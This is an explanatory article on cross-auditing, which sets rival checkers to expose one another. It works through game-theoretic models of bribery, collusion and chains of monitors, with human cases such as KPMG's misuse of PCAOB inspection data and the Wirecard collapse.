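# Cross-auditing between rival checkers with opposed incentives

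## Why does checking the checkers seem to need an endless chain?

In cross-auditing, two or more checkers examine the same work, or each other's reports, and each gains by exposing the others' faults. It is a proposed answer to an old problem of oversight. A person or body that needs work judged, whom economists call the principal, often lacks the skill or time to judge it and hires a checker, such as an auditor, inspector or referee. But the checker has interests and limits too, so the principal has reason to want a second checker over the first, a third over the second, and so on in an endless regress. Economists have studied this regress mainly as a question of incentives, using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

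The problem arises with company accounts. Shareholders in a large company cannot go through its ledgers, so they rely on an audit firm to examine the accounts and sign a report on them. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress set up in 2002, checks the audit firms in turn by inspecting a selection of each firm's audits. For 2013, the inspectors examined 50 audits by KPMG, one of the largest firms, and found deficiencies in 23, according to Institutional Investor's *SEC: KPMG Employees Used Stolen Data, Cheated on Exams*.

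KPMG then hired one of the officials who had inspected it. Senior staff obtained the board's confidential lists of the audits it planned to inspect, and had work papers for some audits revised after the audit reports had gone out, so that the inspectors would find less to criticise. The firm admitted this and paid a $50 million penalty to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets (SEC, *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data*, 2019). The SEC also alleged that three PCAOB employees took or leaked inspection material, one of them while she was looking for a job at KPMG. To remedy earlier failures, the SEC had previously ordered KPMG's auditors to take extra training with exams, but some of them shared answers or lowered the pass mark on the server, at times passing with less than a quarter of the questions right.

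The law-firm blog Auditor Liability Bulletin reports that in December 2023 a federal appeals court sent two criminal cases from the affair back for dismissal, after the government conceded that it had not shown the board's information to be "property". The 2013 deficiency rate is also not a guide to current audits, since Bramwell (2026), in *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*, reports continued improvement across a broad range of firms in 2025. Still, a deficiency rate is only as reliable as the inspections behind it, and KPMG had found a way to improve its rate without doing better audits.

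The SEC oversees the PCAOB and approves its budget every year. When the SEC approved $362.1 million for 2026, its chairman, Paul Atkins, called this oversight "a crucial check," according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026). He was concerned about the board's considerable power over audit firms and the burdens it might impose, so the worry at this level is as much that the checker will be too zealous as that it will be too lax.

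In Germany, doubts about the auditors extended to their regulator in 2020. The payments company Wirecard had collapsed over a 1.9 billion euro hole in its accounts, which the audit firm EY had audited for years. The head of the agency that regulated EY then told lawmakers that he had traded in Wirecard shares weeks before the collapse (Reuters, *Germany promises to probe audit regulator's Wirecard dealings*, 2020). His superiors relieved him of his duties until they had the facts. Reuters noted at the time that there was no evidence he had broken any rules, so a principal can evidently lose confidence in a checker without proof of a fault.

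### The guardians and their guards

*But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz, 2007) traces the question back to Rome and Athens. It was the economist Leonid Hurwicz's Nobel lecture, given the year he shared the prize for mechanism design, the study of how to write rules under which self-interested people bring about the result the rule-writer wants. The Roman satirist Juvenal wrote that a husband gains nothing by putting his wife under guard, since nobody can trust the guards either. Some five centuries earlier, Plato had taken the opposite view. In the *Republic*, Socrates remarks that a guardian of the city is the last person who should get drunk and not know where he is, and his companion Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard.

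Hurwicz reasoned that if Juvenal is right, the guards need second-level guards, who need third-level guards, and so on. The supply of guards is finite. Letting each guard watch several others makes the supply go further, but the guards may still run out of capacity.

Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, give a reason to doubt that a long chain of checkers is better than a short one. A self-interested checker turns down a bribe because somebody might find out. A second checker with nobody above him runs no such risk, so he takes the bribe and becomes useless to the principal. Adding a third doesn't help, because then the third has nobody above him. In a chain of ten, the tenth checker takes bribes, so the ninth has nobody to fear, and then neither does the eighth, and so on down to the first checker, who inspects the work itself.

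Hurwicz thought the problem was less hopeless than this, because what he called "casual empiricism" shows that plenty of rules do get enforced, if imperfectly. One of his several explanations was that enforcement is sometimes physical. Spikes slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit, and some tribes in Washington state once left offenders without a boat on an island too far out to swim from. He ranked this explanation as perhaps the least important. Few judgements about the quality of work can be left to a physical device, and someone has to maintain the device.

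He put more weight on guardians he called intervenors, whose ethics rule out corruption and who have the power, money or standing to discourage it in those below them. He thought they were rare but did exist, and gave certain judges as examples. Glaucon, on this reading, assumed that all guardians are intervenors. One intervenor at the right level is enough to stop the regress. But the principal must know who the intervenors are, and somebody who could reliably tell honest checkers from dishonest ones would have much less need to have the checkers checked.

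Elections are another way to avoid an endless chain. Suppose the police and their supervisors are both corrupt, but the supervisors are elected. Because voters can remove them, the supervisors have a reason to make the police do their job. The voters are third-level guardians and the police guard the voters, so the chain becomes a loop and nobody in it needs unusual virtue. (Hurwicz also sketched a small loop of guards who watch one another.) The argument works only if voters can tell that something is wrong, which is plausible for bribery they encounter every week but much less so for a flawed audit.

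Hurwicz's last example comes closest to cross-auditing. Members of an agency were taking bribes and passing a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to theirs. Unelected higher judicial officials set up a sting and had the corrupt members arrested. Hurwicz supposed that they acted out of self-interest, since doing so advanced their careers and protected them from blame. If so, the chain stopped at people who gained by exposing the corruption below them, whether or not they were honest.

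He concluded that an endless chain of bad guardians is logically possible but not inevitable, and he cited Prohibition, which the United States never managed to enforce, as a rule that had too little support in the society it governed. Other writers are less hopeful. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), the philosopher Onora O'Neill held that the question of who guards the guardians has no complete answer, because every measure against betrayal ultimately depends on trusting somebody. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) concludes that the answer is "no one" if guardians have no ethical motives, neighbours in the chain can strike corrupt bargains, and rewards and punishments are limited.

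### Four ways a checker can fail

How much another checker helps depends on what is wrong with the existing one. Kofman and Lawarrée list three faults. If checking takes effort, the checker may report without having looked properly. If he can make a deal with the person he checks, he may take a bribe to hide what he found. And if he can alter the evidence on his own, he may frame an innocent person, or threaten to, in order to extort money.

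Paying checkers for every fault they report gives lazy ones a reason to look, but it also gives dishonest ones a reason to invent faults. Strulovici (2020), in *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?*, states that to prevent this, the penalty for a wrongful accusation must exceed the reward for making one. This condition is harder to meet than it looks, because someone has to discover that the accusation was false. If that happens one time in four, and the accuser then forfeits the reward, the penalty must be more than three times the reward to make lying unprofitable.

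Economists have mostly studied the faults one at a time. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) proposes a contract that makes the monitor answerable for monitoring, even where monitoring takes effort and nobody else can observe what he sees. Kofman and Lawarrée deal only with bribes. They rule out shirking by assuming that checking takes no effort, and framing by assuming that the checker cannot alter the evidence without the help of the person he is checking.

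They also assume that the checker learns the truth without mistakes. This rules out a fourth fault, which no incentive causes. A checker may work hard, refuse every bribe, accuse nobody falsely, and still be unable to see the error. Higher pay may buy more hours of looking, but those hours are wasted if the checker lacks the knowledge to recognise the error. Another checker helps only if he can see something the first could not. This matters for cross-auditing because a principal who relies on rivals to expose each other learns of trouble when they disagree. Two honest checkers with the same blind spot will agree, and the principal cannot tell their agreement from a clean result.

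### Rivalry for catches and rivalry for clients

Checkers can compete to find faults or to win clients. Cross-auditing depends on the first kind of competition, in which a checker earns more by exposing a fault in the work or in the other checker's report, and is paid by the principal or someone else who wants the faults found. Checkers competing for clients are trying to be hired by the people whose work they will check. Audit firms compete in this way, since a company chooses and pays its own auditor.

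Competition for clients might reward good checking if clients want it. Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year* describes the PCAOB's 2025 interviews with more than 250 chairs of audit committees, the part of a company's board that oversees its auditor. The chairs used inspection reports and compared their auditor's deficiencies with those of its peers. They also valued good communication and familiar people on the audit team. A careful auditor can offer all of these, but so can an accommodating one if its inspection results look good, and the interviews don't show which kind wins more business. The KPMG affair shows how far one firm's staff would go to improve those results.

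A compulsory levy on public companies and brokers funds the PCAOB, so an audit firm cannot switch to a more lenient inspector. This removes the pressure on inspectors to please clients, but it doesn't pay them to expose a colleague.

### Good and bad equilibria

Whether competing to catch faults keeps checkers honest depends on what each expects the other to do. The standard tool for such questions is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices (one per player) in which no player would gain by changing only their own choice.

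Suppose two checkers have found the same fault, and the person responsible offers each a bribe worth 2 to hide it. If only one checker reports the fault, that checker collects a reward of 3 from the principal. The other keeps the bribe but suffers a penalty of 3, for a net gain of −1. If both report, neither gets anything beyond normal wages. The arrangement is Kofman and Lawarrée's, and the figures are only illustrative. Each cell gives the first checker's gain and then the second's.

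| | Second checker reports | Second checker hides |
|---|---|---|
| **First checker reports** | 0, 0 | 3, −1 |
| **First checker hides** | −1, 3 | 2, 2 |

If the second checker reports, the first gets 0 by reporting and −1 by hiding. If the second hides, the first gets 3 by reporting and 2 by hiding. Reporting is better either way, and the same holds for the second checker, so both report. This is the only Nash equilibrium in the table, although both checkers would prefer the bottom right-hand corner, where both hide and get 2 each. This game is a prisoner's dilemma, named after the story of two suspects in separate cells. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess, although both would do better if both stayed silent. The dilemma helps the police get confessions, and a principal who hires two checkers can try to put them in the same position as the suspects.

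If the reward drops from 3 to 1 and nothing else changes, both checkers reporting is still an equilibrium, because when one reports, the other gets 0 by reporting and −1 by hiding. But both hiding is now an equilibrium too, because when one hides, the other gets 2 by hiding and only 1 by reporting. The same two people under the same rules can therefore be fully honest or fully corrupt, depending on what each believes about the other. Kofman and Lawarrée find the same two equilibria in a version of their model where the second checker comes only some of the time, and they expect the corrupt one to prevail because both checkers are better off in it. Raising the penalty from 3 to 100 doesn't remove the corrupt equilibrium, because nobody is penalized when both hide, so hiding still brings 2 and reporting 1.

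Hurwicz also argued that a Nash equilibrium is not self-enforcing, though it is often called that because nobody gains by leaving it. That reasoning considers only the moves that the rules allow, and it assumes that somebody will deliver the promised rewards and penalties. People also consider illegal moves, and what Hurwicz called the "true game" includes them. Enforcement succeeds when the illegal moves are less attractive than the legal ones. That can depend on how many others are already cheating, since a normally law-abiding player may see no advantage in being the only one obeying the rules. The table above gives each checker two moves. It leaves out agreeing on a story beforehand, which is why Kofman and Lawarrée require the principal to keep the two checkers from communicating. It also leaves out obtaining the inspector's list.

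## How can paying checkers to expose each other end the chain?

The bribery table above uses assumed values for the bribe, the reward and the penalty. In Kofman and Lawarrée's model, the size each must be depends on what the person being checked would lose if the truth came out. This person, whom economists call the agent, runs an operation for the principal, and only he knows whether he is highly productive. If he is, he gains by passing for an unproductive agent, much as a regulated water company with low costs gains by claiming that they are high. This gain is his rent, π, which is 100 in the worked example below.

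A checker who visits the agent learns his type at once, without effort or error. If the agent is productive, the checker also gets proof. The checker can suppress this proof with the agent's help but cannot fabricate it, so he can never back up a false report. Economists call such proof hard evidence. The agent's only defence is to offer a bribe. Exposure would cost him only his rent of 100, so he will spend up to that amount on bribes.

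### A bounty for a single checker

The simplest way to fight the bribe is for the principal to pay the checker a bounty, but only for a confirmed report. The agent will pay the checker up to 100 to stay silent, so the bounty must be 100. The checker then reports, and the principal recovers the agent's rent of 100 but pays all of it to the checker. This stops the bribery but leaves the principal no richer, and he still owes the checker a wage.

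Threatening the agent with something worse than the loss of his rent makes him willing to pay a larger bribe. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (1993), an earlier paper by the same two economists, shows that a heavier punishment for a dishonest manager raises the bribe he may offer his auditor. If exposure also meant a prison term that the agent would pay 50 to avoid, he would bid up to 150 for silence, and a bounty of 100 would no longer be enough. In the 1993 paper, shareholders could get round this by sending, at random, an expensive external auditor who never took bribes. The 1996 model has no such auditor, and every checker in it will take a large enough bribe, so the question is whether the principal can still afford to get honest reports.

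### Two checkers who report at the same time

Now the principal sends two checkers, who report simultaneously. If their reports agree, each gets his wage and nothing more from the principal. If they disagree, the honest checker produces his evidence and the principal pays him a reward R. The other checker keeps his bribe B but suffers a punishment P. The punishment can be anything from disgrace to prison, and it brings the principal no money. With B = 50, R = 60 and P = 60, the payoffs on top of the wage are as follows, with the first checker's listed first.

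| | Second checker reports | Second checker hides |
|---|---|---|
| **First checker reports** | 0, 0 | 60, −10 (R, B − P) |
| **First checker hides** | −10, 60 (B − P, R) | 50, 50 (B, B) |

Truth is the only equilibrium if two conditions hold. First, a checker who expects the other to report must not gain by hiding. Reporting pays him 0 and hiding pays B − P, so P must be at least B. Second, a checker who expects the other to hide must gain by reporting. Reporting pays him R and hiding pays B, so R must be more than B. The agent has to bribe both checkers, because one honest report is enough to expose him, and he has only π to spend. If he splits it evenly, neither bribe can exceed π/2. The principal therefore doesn't need to know what the agent is offering. An R above π/2 and a P of at least π/2 are enough, and in the example π/2 is 50.

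An uneven split doesn't help the agent. However he divides his 100, one of the checkers gets 50 or less, and that checker does better by reporting, no matter what he expects the other to do. If the agent offers 90 and 10, the checker with 90 may well hide the evidence and accept the punishment of 60, since he still keeps 30. But the checker with 10 reports, so the agent has spent 90 for nothing. To bribe both, he would need at least 60 for each, or 120 in all.

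Kofman and Lawarrée also cap the reward at π, because a larger reward would let the agent and a checker profit by arranging an exposure and sharing the proceeds.

Within these limits, the scheme costs the principal much less than the bounty did. He had to pay the bounty of 100 every time, but he never pays the reward of 60, because both checkers report and neither has a liar to expose. He recovers 100 and pays two wages. He saves money partly because the agent can offer each checker only half the bribe, and partly because he rewards checkers only for exposing each other, not for exposing the agent.

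If R falls from 60 to 40, below the bribe, the principal can no longer count on the truth, because joint lying returns as a second equilibrium, as it did when the reward in the earlier table dropped to 1. The agent then needs to pay each checker only a little over 40, so he keeps nearly 20 of his rent.

The chain of ten checkers failed because of the last one, but here neither checker is last, since each checks the other at the same time. The principal doesn't need to know anything about the agent's productivity. He only has to notice that two reports differ and recognise proof when he sees it, which is easier than judging the work. But if the proof is a technical argument he can't follow, he can't tell the honest checker from the liar.

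### A second checker who comes only sometimes

Kofman and Lawarrée argue that cost keeps this effective device from being used more, since few tax authorities could afford to double their auditors. An authority can save money by sending one checker and, if he gives a clean report, sending a second with probability γ. No second check is needed if the first checker exposes the agent. Neither checker knows whether he is first or second. One would expect a heavier punishment to make up for less frequent second checks, so that ten times the punishment would allow a tenth of the checks.

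This is right for a checker who expects his colleagues to be honest. He reasons that he must be first, since an honest first checker would have exposed the agent and the principal would not have sent anyone else. If he takes a bribe, he faces the punishment P with probability γ, so he refuses any bribe smaller than γP. With γ = 0.5 and P = 60, the threshold is 30, and doubling P doubles it.

If a checker instead expects his colleagues to be corrupt, he will accept any bribe above 20 when γ = 0.5 and R is 60. There is one follow-up for every two first visits, so he has a one-in-three chance of being second. Reporting earns him R only if he is second, because only then is there a liar to expose, so refusing the bribe is worth 20 to him on average. If he accepts, he keeps the bribe for certain, because any checker who comes after him will take one too. The agent can afford up to 66.7 per bribe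 (100/1.5), because he pays one for certain and a second half of the time. At 20 each, the bribes cost him 30 on average and he keeps 70.

In general, the checker's minimum is Rγ/(1 + γ) and the agent's maximum is π/(1 + γ). Neither depends on the punishment P, because colluders never suffer it, so the corrupt equilibrium survives however large P is. To eliminate it through the reward alone, the principal would need Rγ to exceed π. With γ = 0.5, that means a reward of more than 200, twice the maximum. Even if the second visit were certain, the reward would have to exceed 100, whereas anything over 50 was enough when the checkers reported simultaneously. It would have to be higher because a checker who comes first and tells the truth has no colleague to expose and earns no reward, and since he doesn't know whether he is first or second, he can count on only half of it.

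Always telling the second checker that he is second doesn't help either. He then knows that the first checker lied and that reporting is sure to earn him 60, so he won't accept a bribe below 60. But the first checker now knows that he is first and that the agent will bribe the second. He therefore hides the evidence for almost nothing, and the agent pays little more than 60 in total even if the second checker comes.

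The agent might try to tell the checkers which of them is first by offering them different bribes. Kofman and Lawarrée show that he has no reason to. He would have to pay at least R to a checker who knew he was second, so he would be tempted to make that checker think he was first. The checkers can therefore believe the bribes only if the amounts are equal, and equal bribes don't reveal the order.

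### Keeping the second checker's place uncertain

The principal can fix this by telling the second checker his position with probability ξ. The principal never tells the first checker his position, and the agent doesn't learn whether the second checker was told. A checker who knows he is second will not accept a bribe of less than R to stay silent, and the first checker cannot tell whether such a checker will follow him.

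Let γ and ξ both be 0.5, with R = 85 and P = 220. Suppose the agent offers every checker the same bribe of less than 85, and every checker who hasn't been told his place in the sequence is willing to be corrupt. After the agent bribes the first checker, there is a one-in-four chance that an informed checker follows and exposes them both. The agent therefore keeps his rent three times in four, which is worth 75 to him on average. He always pays the first bribe and has a one-in-four chance of also paying an uninformed follower, so the most he can offer each checker without losing money on average is 75/1.25, or 60.

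A checker who has heard nothing is first four times out of five. If he is first, there is a one-in-four chance that an informed colleague will follow. Taking the bribe therefore carries a one-in-five chance overall of the punishment of 220, for an expected cost of 44. There is also a one-in-five chance that he is second, in which case taking the bribe means giving up a reward of 85, for an expected loss of 17. He therefore wants at least 61, but the agent can pay only 60, so they don't make a deal. If the punishment were 200, he would want only 57 and they would agree.

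Offering every checker 85 would successfully bribe the informed ones too, but at an average cost of 127.5. The agent could instead offer little to the first checker and 85 to the second. The first would accept very little if the size of the offer convinced him that he was first, because he could then rely on the agent to bribe his successor. But the agent would be tempted to offer the second checker the small bribe too, hoping that he didn't know his place. This is unprofitable only if the small bribe is at least 70. Adding the second checker's 85, which is paid half of the time, brings the average cost to 112.5, again more than the rent.

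Kofman and Lawarrée's general result is that collusion fails if R is greater than both of these:

- π / (1 + γ − γξ)
- [π − (π + P)γξ] / [γ(1 − ξ)]

Both come to 80 in the example, so a reward of 85 is enough. Because P now appears in the conditions, the principal can trade heavier punishments for rarer follow-ups. If he cuts follow-ups to one in ten and leaves ξ at 0.5, a reward of 96 and a punishment of 1,805 are enough. It is unclear whether any organisation could impose a punishment eighteen times the rent.

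The proof covers only cases in which uninformed checkers always take bribes or never do, not those in which they sometimes do. Kofman and Lawarrée do not claim that their earlier impossibility result is robust. It depends on capping the reward at π, and they present it mainly to show how much a little uncertainty can change. They had the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in mind. A congressional committee had investigated bribery and cover-ups among its senior managers, but the law forbade the IRS to release tax returns outside the Treasury, so outside auditors could hardly help and IRS employees would have to check each other.

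Later work relies more heavily on secrecy. In *Sweet Lemons* (2018), von Negenborn and Pollrich describe a mechanism with a single checker, in which the principal randomly draws the payments to the checker and the agent and tells only the checker the result. The title refers to the used-car market, where buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones may offer so little that nobody sells. A bribe can fail for the same reason, because the agent doesn't know what the checker was told. They prove that even when the checker and agent are free to collude, the principal can achieve whatever he could if the checker's information were public, without paying the checker anything on average.

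Ortner and Chassang found that varying a checker's pay at random, and telling only the checker, makes it cheaper to deter wrongdoing. Suppose an agent gains 100 from wrongdoing if he isn't exposed, and the checker's reward for exposing him is 20 or 80 with equal probability. Only the checker knows which. A bribe of 80 always works and leaves the agent 20. A bribe of 20 works half the time and leaves him 80 when it does, or 40 on average, so he offers 20 and the checker exposes him half the time. If the reward were known to be 50, the same on average, he would offer 50 and escape every time.

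Taken at face value, *Sweet Lemons* makes the rival checker unnecessary. But its scheme requires more of the principal, who must be able to make both the agent's and the checker's payments depend on the draw, and keep the draw secret from the agent. Von Negenborn and Pollrich point out that auditing already has some of these features. A division manager may not know whether an audit is routine or a response to suspicious figures, and shop staff don't know which customer is a mystery shopper.

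### A bet against the other agent

Rewards for exposure work because a checker can collect the reward R when his colleague is hiding evidence, but gains nothing from it when his colleague is honest. This has little to do with bribes and is an example of a principle that *Information About Other Agents in Mechanism Design* (2024) explains. A principal can eliminate an unwanted equilibrium by letting somebody propose a different rule, provided that the proposer gains from it in that equilibrium but not in the one the principal prefers.

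Ma, Moore and Turnbull (1988), in *Stopping agents from "cheating"*, applied this idea to a setting without bribes or evidence. They started from a model by Demski and Sappington in which a principal has two managers whose costs tend to be high or low together, so the principal pays less to a manager who claims high costs if the other claims low ones. Under the best such contract, honesty by both managers is an equilibrium. But both managers prefer another equilibrium, in which they always behave as if their costs were high. They can reach it without exchanging money or speaking.

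Demski and Sappington's solution was to pay one manager enough to make honesty his best choice whatever the other did, which is expensive. Ma, Moore and Turnbull's solution costs nothing. The principal offers one manager a range of extra production levels, and that manager can signal how much the other is cheating by choosing among them. This leaves a single equilibrium, in which both managers are honest and nobody uses the extra options.

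The version in Glover (2012), *Explicit and Implicit Incentives for Multiple Agents*, amounts to a bet. Suppose that when manager A's costs are high, manager B's are also high seven times in ten. The principal offers A a bet that pays just under 30 if B claims high costs and loses 70 if B claims low ones. If B is honest, A's expected winnings are just under 21 and his expected losses are 21, so he declines. If B always claims high costs, A would win every time, so he accepts. This destabilizes the equilibrium where both claim high costs.

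Unlike Kofman and Lawarrée's reward, the bet doesn't require A to prove anything. The principal settles it by looking at what B claims. But he has to know how often B's costs are actually high. If they're high eight times in ten, A makes about 10 on average by betting against an honest colleague. The bet also doesn't stop B from paying A more than 30 not to take it, whereas Kofman and Lawarrée set their reward to outbid a bribe.

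The words "just under 30" matter because A can always find a slightly better bet but never a best one. The closer his chosen production level comes to the ordinary one for high costs, the more he wins, but if he reaches it there is no bet. The unwanted equilibrium disappears partly because the theory requires each player to have a best choice. The economist Matthew Jackson objected in 1992 that this exploits a weakness in the concept of equilibrium, and Glover agrees that it makes such mechanisms a poor guide to real institutions.

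Glover's own alternative replaces informing on a colleague with confession. Each manager can choose one additional production level, which appeals to him only if his costs are low and he was about to pretend otherwise. The principal promises not to punish anyone who chooses it. A manager then needs to assume only that his colleague won't choose an option that leaves the colleague worse off in every case. The principal pays more than the theoretical minimum, but he can make the difference as small as he likes. Glover sees something similar in ordinary budgeting, where a manager who pads his budget and then beats the target has in effect confessed to the padding.

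### The assumptions behind the result

In Kofman and Lawarrée's model, checkers never miss evidence. If they did, the principal could not tell an honest checker who had overlooked the evidence from one who had taken a bribe to hide it. If γ = 0.5, P = 220 and each checker independently overlooked the evidence one time in ten, an honest first checker would lose about 10 on average for every productive agent he visited. He would want a higher wage or a milder punishment, and a milder punishment would make bribery worthwhile again. Checking also takes no effort in the model, so checkers need no incentive to look hard for faults they don't expect to find.

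The rewards are safe only because nobody can forge evidence. Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2008) find in *Bribery vs. extortion* that the rewards that stop checkers from taking bribes also give them a reason to extort money. A principal who fears this may do better to allow some bribery, but he should never tolerate extortion, because it discourages good behaviour. One safeguard is to let the accused respond. Glover describes a mechanism he developed with colleagues, in which each person can challenge what others have said about him, on terms that make a challenge worthwhile only if those others lied. It works only if everyone except the principal already knows the truth and the principal can impose large penalties.

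The two checkers must also be unable to make deals with each other. Kofman and Lawarrée think this assumption is reasonable when the principal can draw on a large pool of checkers, as a government can. *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (2017) shows how it can fail. A client pays two cloud companies to run the same computation and compares their answers, under a contract that puts them in a prisoner's dilemma. The companies can escape the dilemma by signing their own contract to submit the same wrong answer. This contract is a program that holds a deposit from each company. If only one company breaks the agreement, the program gives both deposits to the other.

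In the table above, a deposit of 20 would be enough to make hiding the evidence better than reporting it, whatever the other checker does. If his colleague hides it, a checker would get 50 by hiding and 40 by reporting (the reward of 60 less his deposit). If his colleague reports it, he would get nothing by reporting and 10 by hiding, because his colleague's forfeited deposit of 20 more than covers his net loss of 10.

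The client can respond with a contract that lets one company secretly report the collusion and exempts that company from the penalty. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of ways to verify outsourced computation, calls this the traitor's contract. With it on offer, neither company can trust the other to keep their deal, even if a deposit backs it.

The model also assumes that the checkers meet only once and that the principal keeps his promises. Collusion is more likely if the checkers expect to work together again. According to *Collusion and Renegotiation in a Principal-Supervisor-Agent Relationship*, a contract that rules out collusion can be wasteful once everyone has acted on it, which gives the parties a reason to renegotiate. If they can, the best available contract sometimes makes collusion certain. The principal faces a similar temptation to stop making occasional follow-up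 visits. As long as the scheme works, every clean report is true, so he pays each second checker a wage to tell him what he already knows. If he stops sending them and the first checker finds out, the bribes start again.

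## When can no affordable reward keep a chain of checkers honest?

Kofman and Lawarrée's scheme relies on a principal who recognises proof and pays as promised. Without one, the checkers have to discipline one another. Hurwicz's lecture included a loop for this purpose, in which guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. Hurwicz said that the loop works if "watching" a guard makes him truthful, but this assumes much of what needs to be proved.

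Strulovici describes the loop with three people: B monitors A, C monitors how B monitors A, and A monitors how C monitors B. He objects that the loop looks vulnerable to collusion, partly because each person indirectly controls his own monitor. Suppose A keeps a company's accounts, B audits them and C reviews the audit. If B finds a fraud, A can threaten to report C for a careless review unless C finds fault with B's audit.

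Levine and Modica (2016) fully analysed a related loop in *Peer discipline and incentives within groups*. The loop is made up of members of a group such as a farm lobby, where every farmer wants the subsidies but would rather leave the lobbying to others. The members first agree on what each will contribute. Each then audits the neighbour on one side, checking in the first round whether he contributed and in later rounds whether he carried out his audit in the previous round. Each audit gives a good or bad signal, and a bad one brings a fixed punishment.

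Suppose the punishment is 100 and an audit costs 10. A member who did his last audit gets a bad signal 10% of the time, while one who skipped it gets a bad signal 60% of the time. If another round is certain to follow, skipping an audit saves 10 but adds 50 to the expected punishment. Auditing is therefore worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least one in five. In general, the threat of punishment can keep members auditing if the cost of an audit divided by the punishment is less than the increase in the chance of a bad signal from skipping it.

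The punishment can stay at 100 forever because each round looks like the one before, but only if nobody knows which round will be the last. If the checkers knew, nobody would audit in the last round, so they could safely skip the audit in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

Levine and Modica's auditors decide only whether to audit, so they cannot take a bribe to hide a bad signal, or invent one. But the group can still call off the audits. Once everyone has contributed, the audits only lower members' payoffs, so members would cancel them if they could meet again without any loss. Everyone foresees this, so nobody contributes in the first place. The scheme therefore works only if holding a second meeting lowers payoffs enough to deter it. In the example, the audits and punishments still to come after any audit round lower each member's payoff by 5 on average, so a meeting must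 lower it by at least 5. As an extreme way to prevent a second meeting, Levine and Modica suggest that everybody smash their phones with a hammer after the first. The farmers have a common interest in preserving the scheme, but checkers who work for a principal may have a common interest in getting rid of it.

### Bargains between neighbours

*Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* arranges the checkers in a chain instead of a loop and allows both bribes and false accusations. Checker 1 investigates whether a suspect committed a crime. If he reports nothing, the case ends. If he accuses the suspect, checker 2 investigates whether the accusation was wrongful, meaning that checker 1 had no proof. If checker 2 accuses checker 1, checker 3 investigates that accusation, and so on. Each accusation earns the accuser a reward and costs the accused a fine.

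Strulovici (2016), in *Can rules and institutions be sustained by self-interested agents?*, explains that the principal would want so many levels because someone else has to find out what a checker really did, whether the principal fines the checker for botching a case or pays him for solving it.

When checker 2 finds that checker 1 lied, checker 1 can offer a bribe for silence. If the fine for checker 1 is 50 and the reward for checker 2 is 40, any bribe between 40 and 50 leaves both better off. To prevent this, the reward must be at least as large as the fine that checker 1 would escape. It must also cover the risk of a false accusation by checker 3, which checker 2 avoids by saying nothing. The bounty for a single checker also had to be large enough to prevent bribery, but in a chain the principal must offer such a reward at every link.

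A checker who reaches his turn has four strategies. In the table, R is his reward for an accusation, P is his fine if the next checker accuses him, c is the cost of investigating, λ is the chance that an investigation exposes a real fault, and γ is the chance that the previous checker lied. The next checker investigates honestly with probability β and accuses regardless of the facts with probability δ.

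| Strategy | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Investigate and report truthfully | λγ(R − δP) − c |
| Accuse blindly, without investigating | R − (λβ + δ)P |
| Investigate, then accuse whatever the result | λγ(R − δP) + (1 − λγ)[R − (λβ + δ)P] − c |
| Close the case without investigating | 0 |

Let R be 100, c 10 and λ 0.9. The previous checker lied half the time, and the next one investigates honestly half the time and otherwise closes the case, so γ and β are 0.5 and δ is 0. With a fine of 100, investigating and reporting truthfully earns 35, while accusing without investigating earns 55. Investigating and then accusing regardless of the result earns about 65. A liar pays the fine only 45% of the time, so inventing accusations remains profitable until the fine reaches 222.

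But a checker who faces a fine of 222 will pay up to 222 for silence, so the next checker's reward must be at least 222. To stop that next checker from inventing accusations, his fine must be at least 494. If the same probabilities hold further along, the checker after him needs a reward of 494 and faces a fine of 1,097. Each checker's fine has to exceed his reward because some lies go undetected, and his reward has to match the previous checker's fine because the two could otherwise agree on a bribe.

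Rewards grow more slowly if the next checker often accuses people without looking, since a liar then rarely escapes. But blind accusations hit honest checkers too. If the next checker never looked, an honest checker would gain no protection from having investigated, so he would save himself the cost. Strulovici shows that each checker must investigate honestly with a probability of at least c divided by the previous checker's fine. That fine cannot exceed R̄, the largest reward that the principal can afford, because the next checker's reward has to match it. From some round on, each reward must therefore be at least G times the last, where

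G = 1 / [λ(c/R̄) + 1 − c/R̄].

If an investigation costs c = 10 and the maximum reward R̄ is 100, each checker must investigate honestly at least one time in ten. Even if a checker accuses blindly the other nine times, and an investigation catches nine lies in ten, a liar still escapes 1% of the time. G is then 1/0.99, so rewards must rise by about 1% a round. The reward must start at 10 or more to cover the cost of the investigation. If it starts at 10 and grows at this minimum rate, it passes 100 after 230 rounds. With a maximum of 1,000, the reward takes about 4,600 rounds to pass the limit.

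A checker cannot be kept honest if doing so would require more than the maximum reward. Nobody will then distinguish the previous checker's true accusations from his false ones, so he won't investigate either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier checker, back to checker 1. Strulovici proved that if rewards have any upper limit and investigations sometimes fail, no checker in the chain investigates truthfully in an equilibrium without collusion.

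A run of 230 accusations would almost never happen, so the principal will probably never owe the impossible reward. The chain still fails because checker 1 reasons about what would happen if the accusations went that far. Few real officials would think hundreds of steps ahead, and some may stay honest because they expect the next person to check their work. The theorem shows that bounded rewards cannot guarantee honesty among people who think that far ahead and have no other reason to be honest.

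The proof also assumes that investigations can fail. If they never do, λ and G are both 1, and the rewards no longer have to grow. The main theorem assumes that nobody can investigate a checker who reports nothing. If somebody could, taking a bribe to stay silent would also be risky. In a sketch of this case, Strulovici finds that fines must still grow without limit along some path, but only if the chance of detecting a false accusation and the chance of detecting shirking or hidden evidence add up to less than one. If both are 0.4, the larger of the next checker's two possible fines must exceed the previous fine by at least 25%. If both are 0.9, as in the example above, the proof doesn't apply.

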